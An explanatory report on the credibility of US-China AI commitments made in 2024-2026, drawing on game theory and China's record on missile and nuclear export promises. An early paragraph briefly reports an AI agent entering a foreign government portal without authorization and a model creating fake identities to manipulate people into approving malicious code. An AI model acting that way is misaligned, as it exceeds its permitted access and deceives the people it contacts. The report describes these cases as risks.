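# Are US and Chinese Commitments on AI Credible? The Record of Past Technology and Arms Agreements

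## What have the United States and China promised each other about AI?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both train frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at the time. The two governments compete over the technology, but since 2024 they have also talked on and off about its dangers. The talks have produced a handful of promises, most of them in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an AI incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious incidents involving AI systems. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions.

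Each of these is a commitment, meaning a government's public or written promise to do something or refrain from it. Commitments between rivals are hard to trust because either side may gain by breaking its word. The new ones can be judged against the two countries' long record of agreements on missiles, hacking, trade and arms. So far, the two governments have promised less on AI than the headlines suggest, and they describe their promises differently.

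Both countries have some reason to want an arrangement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing points to the risk that non-state actors will gain the means for cyber and biological attacks, and the risk that one country will mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other (summarized by aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Events in 2026 made such worries more concrete. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an AI agent from the American company OpenAI that got into an Australian government portal without authorization, and a model from its competitor Anthropic that created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

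Suspicion is mutual, though. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese state-backed media described the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering to help the United States win.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Official talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit in California the previous November. White House and State Department officials met for one day with a Chinese delegation led by a foreign ministry official. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

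The one substantive result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, and aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this outcome. The promise covers only the decision to launch, so each side remains free to use AI in the sensors, communications and planning software that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would prefer that the two governments agree on red lines and detailed risk assessments, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

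The talks then stopped for about two years, until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The announcement included no agenda, but Bessent said the talks would concern "AI protocols" and aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable.

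The dialogue took roughly eighteen weeks to start. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Those talks took place in the United States the weekend before Xi's state visit. Diplomats and security staff had handled AI in 2024, but in 2026 it became part of the trade talks, alongside tariffs and soybeans, with a finance minister leading the American side. That may give AI more political weight, since both presidents care about trade, but it also makes AI something to bargain with when the trade talks go badly.

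### Two texts from Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the clearest written promises so far. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own text the next day. The two texts differ only slightly. Both governments report a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

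The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both record the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, published a day later, does not mention this agreement, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the state news agency's bulletin on the deal, uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" throughout. Perhaps Xi agreed to the term for joint use only, or was just being polite about it.

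Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" has an older meaning, a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. A future promise about "SI" could therefore be read as covering either every chatbot or only machines that nobody has built yet.

The dates also differ. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026", so a session in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

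Neither government defined an incident. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats at the talks before the summit, but the published wording omits that qualifier. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unclear from the wording whether Washington would have to notify Beijing of a case like the Australian one, in which an American company's model broke into a third country's system and there was no Chinese target.

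CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, a separate issue with a longer history. CBS saw no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Within days, US and Chinese officials gave conflicting views on whether the dialogue should lead to international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, and in the same answer called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its center, as Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)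 reported.

Both were vague on practical details. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

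In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the coming dialogue to let the two sides exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries his remarks and also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the session as still to come and found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

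Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. The Chinese and American accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI barely overlap.

The Chinese account is Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In it, Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep the technology under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Each of these is one leader's proposal, but according to the report, the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The report contains nothing on military decisions.

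The American account comes from an interview Bessent gave to the business channel CNBC the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes it at length, and Bessent's wording shifts during the interview. He first says humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that both sides agree no "major military operation" should start without a human. The phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its target, but "major military operation" probably would not. Without a text, there is no way to know which version Xi heard or accepted.

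So far, the promise is known only from one American official's description of what a Chinese leader agreed to, which is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment. The lack of Chinese confirmation doesn't amount to a denial, since official Chinese accounts of summits leave out a good deal. The promise is also consistent with the Lima statement and with Xi's reported words about human control.

The evidence for "guardrails" is weaker still. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the market-news site BigGo Finance, reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase appears in neither the Xinhua report nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview, so it is best to treat the claim as unconfirmed.

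Neither the Xinhua report nor the Reuters story mentions the dialogue session due in November, so it is unclear whether the two governments held it as planned. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put some of these commitments in writing.

### The ladder of legal forms

A government's promise can be anything from a passing remark to a treaty, and its form affects how serious the consequences of breaking it are and who can undo it. US promises have four levels of formality.

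The weakest form of commitment is an oral remark, in which a leader or minister tells the press what the two sides agreed. The remark may be sincere, but the other side has not put its name to anything. A political commitment, such as a joint statement or understanding, is stronger but not legally binding. Governments make these commitments in communiqués, joint declarations, or parallel texts that each publishes on its own. Breaking one may make a government look unreliable, but it does not violate international law.

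The next level up is the executive agreement, a binding agreement that the president makes alone or with Congress, without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The highest level is the treaty in the American sense, which needs that vote. Both bind the United States equally under international law, but they differ in domestic politics. In China, the State Council concludes agreements with foreign governments, and the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties and important agreements.

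Whatever its title, a document's rung depends on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations. The usual signs are a signed text, language such as "shall", and clauses on entry into force and exit. The public learned of the promises on AI through summit accounts, fact sheets, a speech and an interview, so they all belong on the two lowest rungs.

| Promise | Form | What it requires or forbids | Deadline | Could an outsider see a breach? |
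|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Political commitment, in both governments' accounts | Forbids leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | None | Hardly. Command systems are secret |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Political commitment, in parallel texts | Requires meetings, with no set result | Next session by or in November 2026 | Largely. Either side can say whether a session took place |
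| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment, in parallel texts | Requires a working line. The published wording contains no duty to report any particular incident | None | In part. The opening would be public, a withheld warning would not |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | White House statement about both leaders | Would have both sides say SI | None | Yes. Chinese texts still say AI |
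| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | Prepared remarks by Bessent | An expectation, not a duty | None | Hardly, unless the governments describe the exchange |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Unconfirmed press report | Unknown | Unknown | No. There is no known content to breach |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Oral remark by Bessent | Forbids major military operations without a human, in the narrowest version | None | Hardly. Only leaks or intelligence would show it |

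Most of the promises that an outsider can check are about procedure, such as whether a meeting took place. The higher-stakes promises, on nuclear and other military decisions, concern what happens inside command systems that each side hides from the other. These promises are also easy to meet without giving humans much control, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds arguably counts as human involvement.

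The incident channel falls in between. Its value depends on governments sending warnings that may embarrass them, and a government that stays silent can always say the event was not serious enough to report. It may also not know about the event, since private companies own most of the systems. A list of reportable incidents, with a time limit for each, would make it much easier to judge whether the promise was being kept, without turning it into a treaty. Xiao gave similar advice before the May summit, saying that a sweeping framework was unrealistic and that the two countries should work on narrow matters such as incident communication, shared terms and joint exercises.

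Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai adds that any such list would have to treat the two countries as equals. In Cai's view, China would exchange incident reports and evaluation methods on those terms, but it would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, as quoted by aisafetychina.

### Pledges in wider forums

Both countries have also taken positions on AI in larger groups. In November 2023 both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized that frontier AI could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate on its risks. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's declaration and the United States refused. Both declarations are political commitments and set no limits on any model.

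The main forum on military AI is a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States and China both endorsed its first call to action, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint and China did not. In February 2026, both declined to sign the closing declaration in the Spanish city of A Coruña. Nine months later, Bessent announced that the two presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions. A charitable reading is that the two countries prefer to settle such matters between themselves, but it may also be that neither wants a written commitment.

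In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

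In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States voted for it and China abstained. By late 2025 the United States had reversed its position and voted against a resolution on the same subject. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify, and it has not offered to give up developing them.

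In 2026 the American government opposes international rules on AI in general. It has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, according to Stan. In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump again spoke against global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington instead signs agreements with chosen partners, such as a pact with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about that pact on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as 曾 (Zeng, 2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. But China is building its own group, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

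## What makes a promise between rivals believable?

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. Each government has to judge whether the other will still want to keep its word next year, or under the next leader. A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect a government to keep it because breaking it would do that government more harm than good. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied where this harm comes from and when it outweighs the gain from breaking a promise.

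### The commitment problem

The classic account is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But if the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays any more, a higher price would leave him worse off than not buying. The seller can then only take the offer or lose the sale.

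A promise requires giving up some freedom for the other side's benefit. Schelling's example is the legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts. Without such a device, a deal that suits everyone can fall through. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely offer to stay silent, but both know that once free, the prisoner would have every reason to go to the police.

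Governments often face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but neither can assure the other that it will still keep the deal later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to explain why governments sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Assurances of good intentions do not remove the distrust, because it comes from their situation and exists even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

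Fearon describes three situations in which rivals can't trust each other to keep an agreement. One side may gain a great deal by striking first. One side may be growing stronger, so it could demand better terms later whatever it promises now. German leaders feared Russia's growth in 1914 for this reason. Or a concession may strengthen the side that receives it, helping it demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

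All three could arise with AI. A secret training run might give one country a lead, the balance between the two AI industries keeps shifting, and the governments are bargaining over the same chips that each would use to get ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. But Fearon thinks that, in general, the advantage of striking first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle and rarely causes a war by itself.

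A decisive lead in AI may also look like a prize that two countries cannot divide. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. For example, the leading country could offer to share the benefits of its AI, but its rival would have to trust it to keep sharing once it was far ahead.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two basic ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. The first is tying hands, which means arranging to suffer consequences later if they go back on a commitment. These are usually audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for publicly breaking their word, though it is disputed how far Chinese leaders face them. The second is sinking costs, which means spending money up front, for instance by mobilizing troops, that a bluffing leader would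 be less willing to spend.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either method. Fearon calls this a puzzle because the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

Fearon was writing about threats and crises, but *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) applies his distinction between sinking costs and tying hands to the ways institutions influence governments. The distinction matters for AI because a sunk cost is evidence of what a government wanted when it paid, but gives it no reason to keep the promise afterward. If the two countries built a joint center for inspecting data centers, the money would be gone whether or not they later let the inspectors in. A law that cut off funding for any project closed to inspectors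 would tie a government's hands, at least until the legislature repealed it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two methods. Installment costs are fixed costs that a government commits to paying in the future, such as the yearly expense of a military base abroad. A government pays reducible costs now but can offset them later if it does what it said, as with a refundable deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four methods made a signal more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when they were low. A deposit that each side gets back for complying might therefore suit two governments unwilling to stake much.

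The promises of 2026 make little use of these methods. A government gives up almost nothing by publishing a fact sheet, and Bessent's interview put his own word at stake more than Xi's. This is consistent with *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025), which argues that Schelling's followers have misdescribed the Cold War and that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Its evidence concerns promises to fight, where being bound could lead to nuclear destruction. Being bound to report an AI incident is much less frightening, so governments may accept it more readily, but both sides will probably still ask for ways out of any AI agreement.

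### A promise as a repeated game

A government whose hands are not tied may still keep a promise because it wants the deal to continue. We can use a simple game with invented numbers to work out when that motive is strong enough.

Two governments agree to limit some AI activity, and each year both decide whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3 (R) that year. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 (T) that year. The other side discovers the cheating with probability q, in which case the deal collapses for good and each side gets 1 (P) a year from then on. Otherwise, the deal continues. Each side cares somewhat less about next year than about this one, so it multiplies next year's payoff by a weight d. With d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

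Cheating for one year brings an immediate gain of T − R, which is 2. If the other side finds out, the cheater loses R − P, also 2, in every later year. Counted from today, those losses are worth d(R − P) + d²(R − P) and so on, which adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). With d = 0.9 the total is 18. The cheater suffers this loss only with probability q, so complying pays if q times the loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the condition:

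d · q · (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

The condition is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until it is caught. With the numbers above, 18q must be at least 2, so a yearly detection chance q of about 0.11 is enough. Fairly poor monitoring can support a deal if both sides value its future benefits and cheating brings only a modest gain.

Suppose cheating could bring a decisive lead in AI, raising T to 15. The gain from cheating is 12 and the loss is still 18, so the chance of detection must be at least about 0.67 to deter cheating. If the governments are also less patient, with d = 0.8, the loss shrinks to 8, which is less than the gain, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

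Politics can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that a new leader or an unrelated dispute ends the deal, leaving both sides with P. Each side benefits from next year's cooperation only if the deal survives, so d in the condition becomes d(1 − h). If either government might leave, h must include the risk from both.

| Weight on next year | Chance of political exit each year | Loss if the deal collapses | Detection needed when T = 5 | Detection needed when T = 15 |
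|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 18 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 11.8 | 0.17 | No rate is enough |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8.5 | 0.23 | No rate is enough |
| 0.9 | 25% | 4.2 | 0.48 | No rate is enough |
| 0.8 | None | 8 | 0.25 | No rate is enough |

A 5% chance of exit each year amounts to about 19% over a four-year presidential term. In this game, that is enough to make the high-stakes deal fail, even if nobody has cheated and detection is perfect. The low-stakes deal can withstand a much higher chance of exit.

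Negotiators can therefore reduce what a cheater gains as well as improve detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* proposes comparing AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. The smaller the increase, the more stable the agreement. The paper adds that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the parties then lose more by leaving, which in the game means a larger gap between R and P.

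Schelling proposed dividing a large deal into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment. Schelling also recommended settling minor matters first for "practice", so each side can see that the other values its trust. The AI incident channel could serve this purpose. But small steps help only if no single step is worth cheating on, and cheating might be worthwhile if a secret project produced a decisive lead.

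### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms, but a real inspector may mistake an ordinary data center for a secret one. If false alarms ended the deal in 5% of the years in which both sides comply, the low-stakes deal would need a detection chance of about 0.21 instead of 0.11, and no detection chance would be high enough to sustain the high-stakes deal. More sensitive monitoring can therefore weaken a deal if it also produces more false alarms.

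The game also assumes that both sides have the same payoffs and value the future equally. In practice these differ, so the condition has to hold for each government separately, and whether the deal lasts depends on the side more tempted to cheat. A country that is behind may gain more from cheating, or it may have more to lose from a renewed race.

Another assumption is that the victim can still punish the cheater. Fearon points out that repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, however much they value the future, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. A decisive lead in AI might similarly leave the victim unable to retaliate. If the cheater could keep earning 3 or more a year after the deal collapsed, it would lose nothing by being caught, and no detection rate would be high enough. The figure of 0.67 is therefore optimistic for the case it is meant to describe.

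The payoffs and chances also stay fixed from year to year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption in a much more detailed game about AI, in which a leading and a following country agree to pause their most advanced work. Each can pay for monitoring or advance in secret. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

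But both countries' stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could advance faster and the other side would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Less time to respond calls for more monitoring, which becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the deal impossible from the start.

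Gan takes many of these numbers from a scenario, so they are not forecasts. Still, it seems true that a deal that is stable when signed may become unstable even if neither side changes its mind. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have to last much longer than any of the periods above. A deal between near-equals would be even harder to keep stable, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

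Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation either. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and Gan finds that both may still race even when a pause could work. Assuming permanent punishment is also crude, since two governments that both lose when cooperation collapses would have good reason to start talking again. If a cheater expects to be forgiven, the threat of collapse will deter it less.

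### When keeping a promise proves little

Governments comply with most of their treaties. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that punishment matters little. They attribute most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommend responding with talks, assistance and shared information. They also warn that retaliating over a minor breach can start a long series of reprisals.

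Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that governments may keep most of their promises because they mainly promise what they would have done anyway. They illustrate this with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

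Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their tariff game, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value each period at 95% of the one before. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

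Real agreements give this view some support. SALT II, the second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. In trade, governments agreed to deeper cuts in barriers over time, and they also strengthened enforcement when they created the World Trade Organization. The later arms treaties are harder to explain because they imposed real cuts without provisions for punishment. But Downs and colleagues note that the Soviet political system was changing, so nobody knows how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaties.

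Holding a dialogue session on AI demands very little of either government, so meeting on schedule would be weak evidence that a government would also obey a limit on training frontier models. Breaking even an easy promise, however, is a bad sign for harder ones, unless the failure was an accident. Judging either country's record therefore depends partly on what its government would have done without the promise.

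### Five ways a promise fails

Commitments can fail in five ways, each with a different effect on the other side. The table illustrates each kind of failure with a hypothetical agreement requiring both governments to report serious AI incidents.

| What happens to the promise | What it could look like | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| It never takes legal effect | The presidents sign, but one country's legislature does not approve the agreement | The game never starts |
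| A government reinterprets it | One side says that "SI incidents" include only those involving machines smarter than humans | Cheating is harder to identify, so q falls |
| A government only partly carries it out | The line opens, but one side sends few reports | Cooperation is worth less, so R falls |
| A government openly leaves it | A new leader gives notice and withdraws | Expecting this raises h, which lowers the value of the future |
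| A government secretly breaks it | Officials conceal an incident and say there was none | The cheater collects T until the other side finds out |

Open withdrawal may be legal, since many agreements have an exit clause. The other side loses the benefits of the deal, but it knows about the withdrawal and can respond at once. A covert violation is more dangerous when a head start matters. Partial implementation is harder to judge, because it may result from incompetence or lack of money as easily as from bad faith.

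Reinterpreting a promise is attractive because it lets a government retreat without admitting that it has broken its word. Schelling called this "casuistry" and noted that ambiguous terms make it easier. He also cited a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", which no outsider can measure. He advised negotiators to base such bargains on something observable, even if it is not quite what they care about. For AI, that might mean counting the chips in a building instead of asking what a government intends to do with them.

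A single agreement can fail in several ways at once. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships and restricted new fortifications in the Pacific, but it didn't define "naval base" or "fortification", so it was hard to show that Japan had broken the rules on its islands. Two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. According to research that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. The q in the game therefore has to be the chance that the other side both notices a violation and acts on it.

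## Did China keep its promises on missile and nuclear exports?

China's longest series of technology promises to the United States covers exports of missiles and nuclear equipment. None of these promises was a treaty, and most followed reports of a Chinese shipment to Pakistan or Iran. The United States usually gave something in return, such as lifting sanctions.

Beijing kept its nuclear promises much better than its missile promises. American officials believe the Chinese government no longer directly takes part in nuclear-related proliferation or transfers complete missiles, but Chinese companies still supply parts and materials for other countries' missiles.

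| Date | What China promised | What the United States did | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow international guidelines on missile exports | Lifted sanctions | China delivered 34 missiles to Pakistan that November |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles above a set range and payload | Lifted sanctions | China reportedly helped Pakistan build a missile factory |
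| May 1996 | Not to assist nuclear facilities without international safeguards | Imposed no sanctions for an earlier sale | Largely kept, after early doubts |
| October 1997 | Not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Put a civil nuclear agreement into effect | Largely kept by the government, less clearly by companies |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | Waived sanctions and resumed processing satellite licenses | China published the controls in 2002, but its companies kept supplying parts |

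Most of the public evidence comes from American intelligence, often through leaks to newspapers, and it is sometimes wrong. In 1993 the United States insisted on an inspection of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*, which it suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The inspectors found none, and Chinese officials resented the episode for years.

### The M-11 missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of governments that follow voluntary guidelines on missile exports. The strictest guidelines cover missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, and an annex lists the parts and technology that members should control. China is not a member. It applied in 2004, but the group did not accept it.

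In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range missile that meets this definition. The sanctions affected American exports of satellites and supercomputers to China. In November 1991 and again in February 1992, Beijing tentatively promised to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions in March.

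Eight months later, China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, described the delivery to the Senate in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002). China had probably planned the transfer before President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, according to Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015), although the delivery came soon after that approval and could look like retaliation.

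The US government took eight years to reach a formal finding on the delivery. In August 1993 it imposed new sanctions, but only for M-11 equipment, because a finding on whole missiles would have required a wider ban on American exports. The CIA publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided. It made the finding in November 2000, on the day it waived the penalty. American intelligence had detected the breach, but for years the government was unwilling to act on it.

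In the joint statement of October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the MTCR limits. This wording was meant to make the promise harder to evade. Without it, a seller could quote a missile's range with a heavy warhead and leave the buyer to extend that range by fitting a lighter one.

But the statement did not mention factories. By 1996, American intelligence had reportedly concluded that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a plant to make missiles or their main components. Whether this broke a promise depended on whether China had accepted the MTCR annex as well as the guidelines. The United States had lifted sanctions twice in return for China's promise, but American officials described its scope differently. A State Department fact sheet from 1996 mentioned both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate report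 later found that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, adds that China's promises referred to the original 1987 guidelines. A 1993 revision extended those guidelines to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons.

### Nuclear exports to Pakistan and Iran

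In February 1996 the Washington Times revealed that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory. The magnets fit into the bearings of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The sale was worth only about $70,000.

Chinese leaders said they had not known about the sale. The CIA's director, John Deutch, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, but the Commerce and Treasury departments argued that there was no solid proof. Broad sanctions would also have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse, which had business in China. On 10 May the administration decided against sanctions. The next day, China's foreign ministry said that China "will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities", meaning facilities without international inspections.

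The promise added little to China's existing obligations. In 1992 China had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which already required safeguards on nuclear exports to countries like Pakistan. China's compliance with the new promise was soon in question. In September 1996 the CIA reported that the company involved in the magnet sale had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment, but the State Department did not conclude that China had broken its promise. In 1998 American officials still saw "some contacts" with Pakistan's weapons program.

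Later disputes mostly concerned civilian reactors. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules forbid building reactors in countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Three weeks before the group admitted it, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, so that reactor was exempt. China later justified two more reactors as "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. The United States considers only the first two of the five reactors at the site exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026).

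China gave up more in the case of Iran. It had supplied Iran with 1.8 metric tons of natural uranium in 1991, a transfer that international inspectors discovered only in 2003, and it had planned to build a plant there for converting uranium ore into a gas that can be enriched. Before the October 1997 summit in Washington, China's foreign minister gave the American secretary of state a secret letter promising no new nuclear cooperation with Iran once two small projects were complete.

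Within three months of the promise, a Chinese state company negotiated to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in uranium conversion, with false papers about the buyer. Washington protested, and Beijing reportedly stopped the sale. This is perhaps the best example in the record of how a promise can work, because the Americans found the problem early and the Chinese government could fix it with one order.

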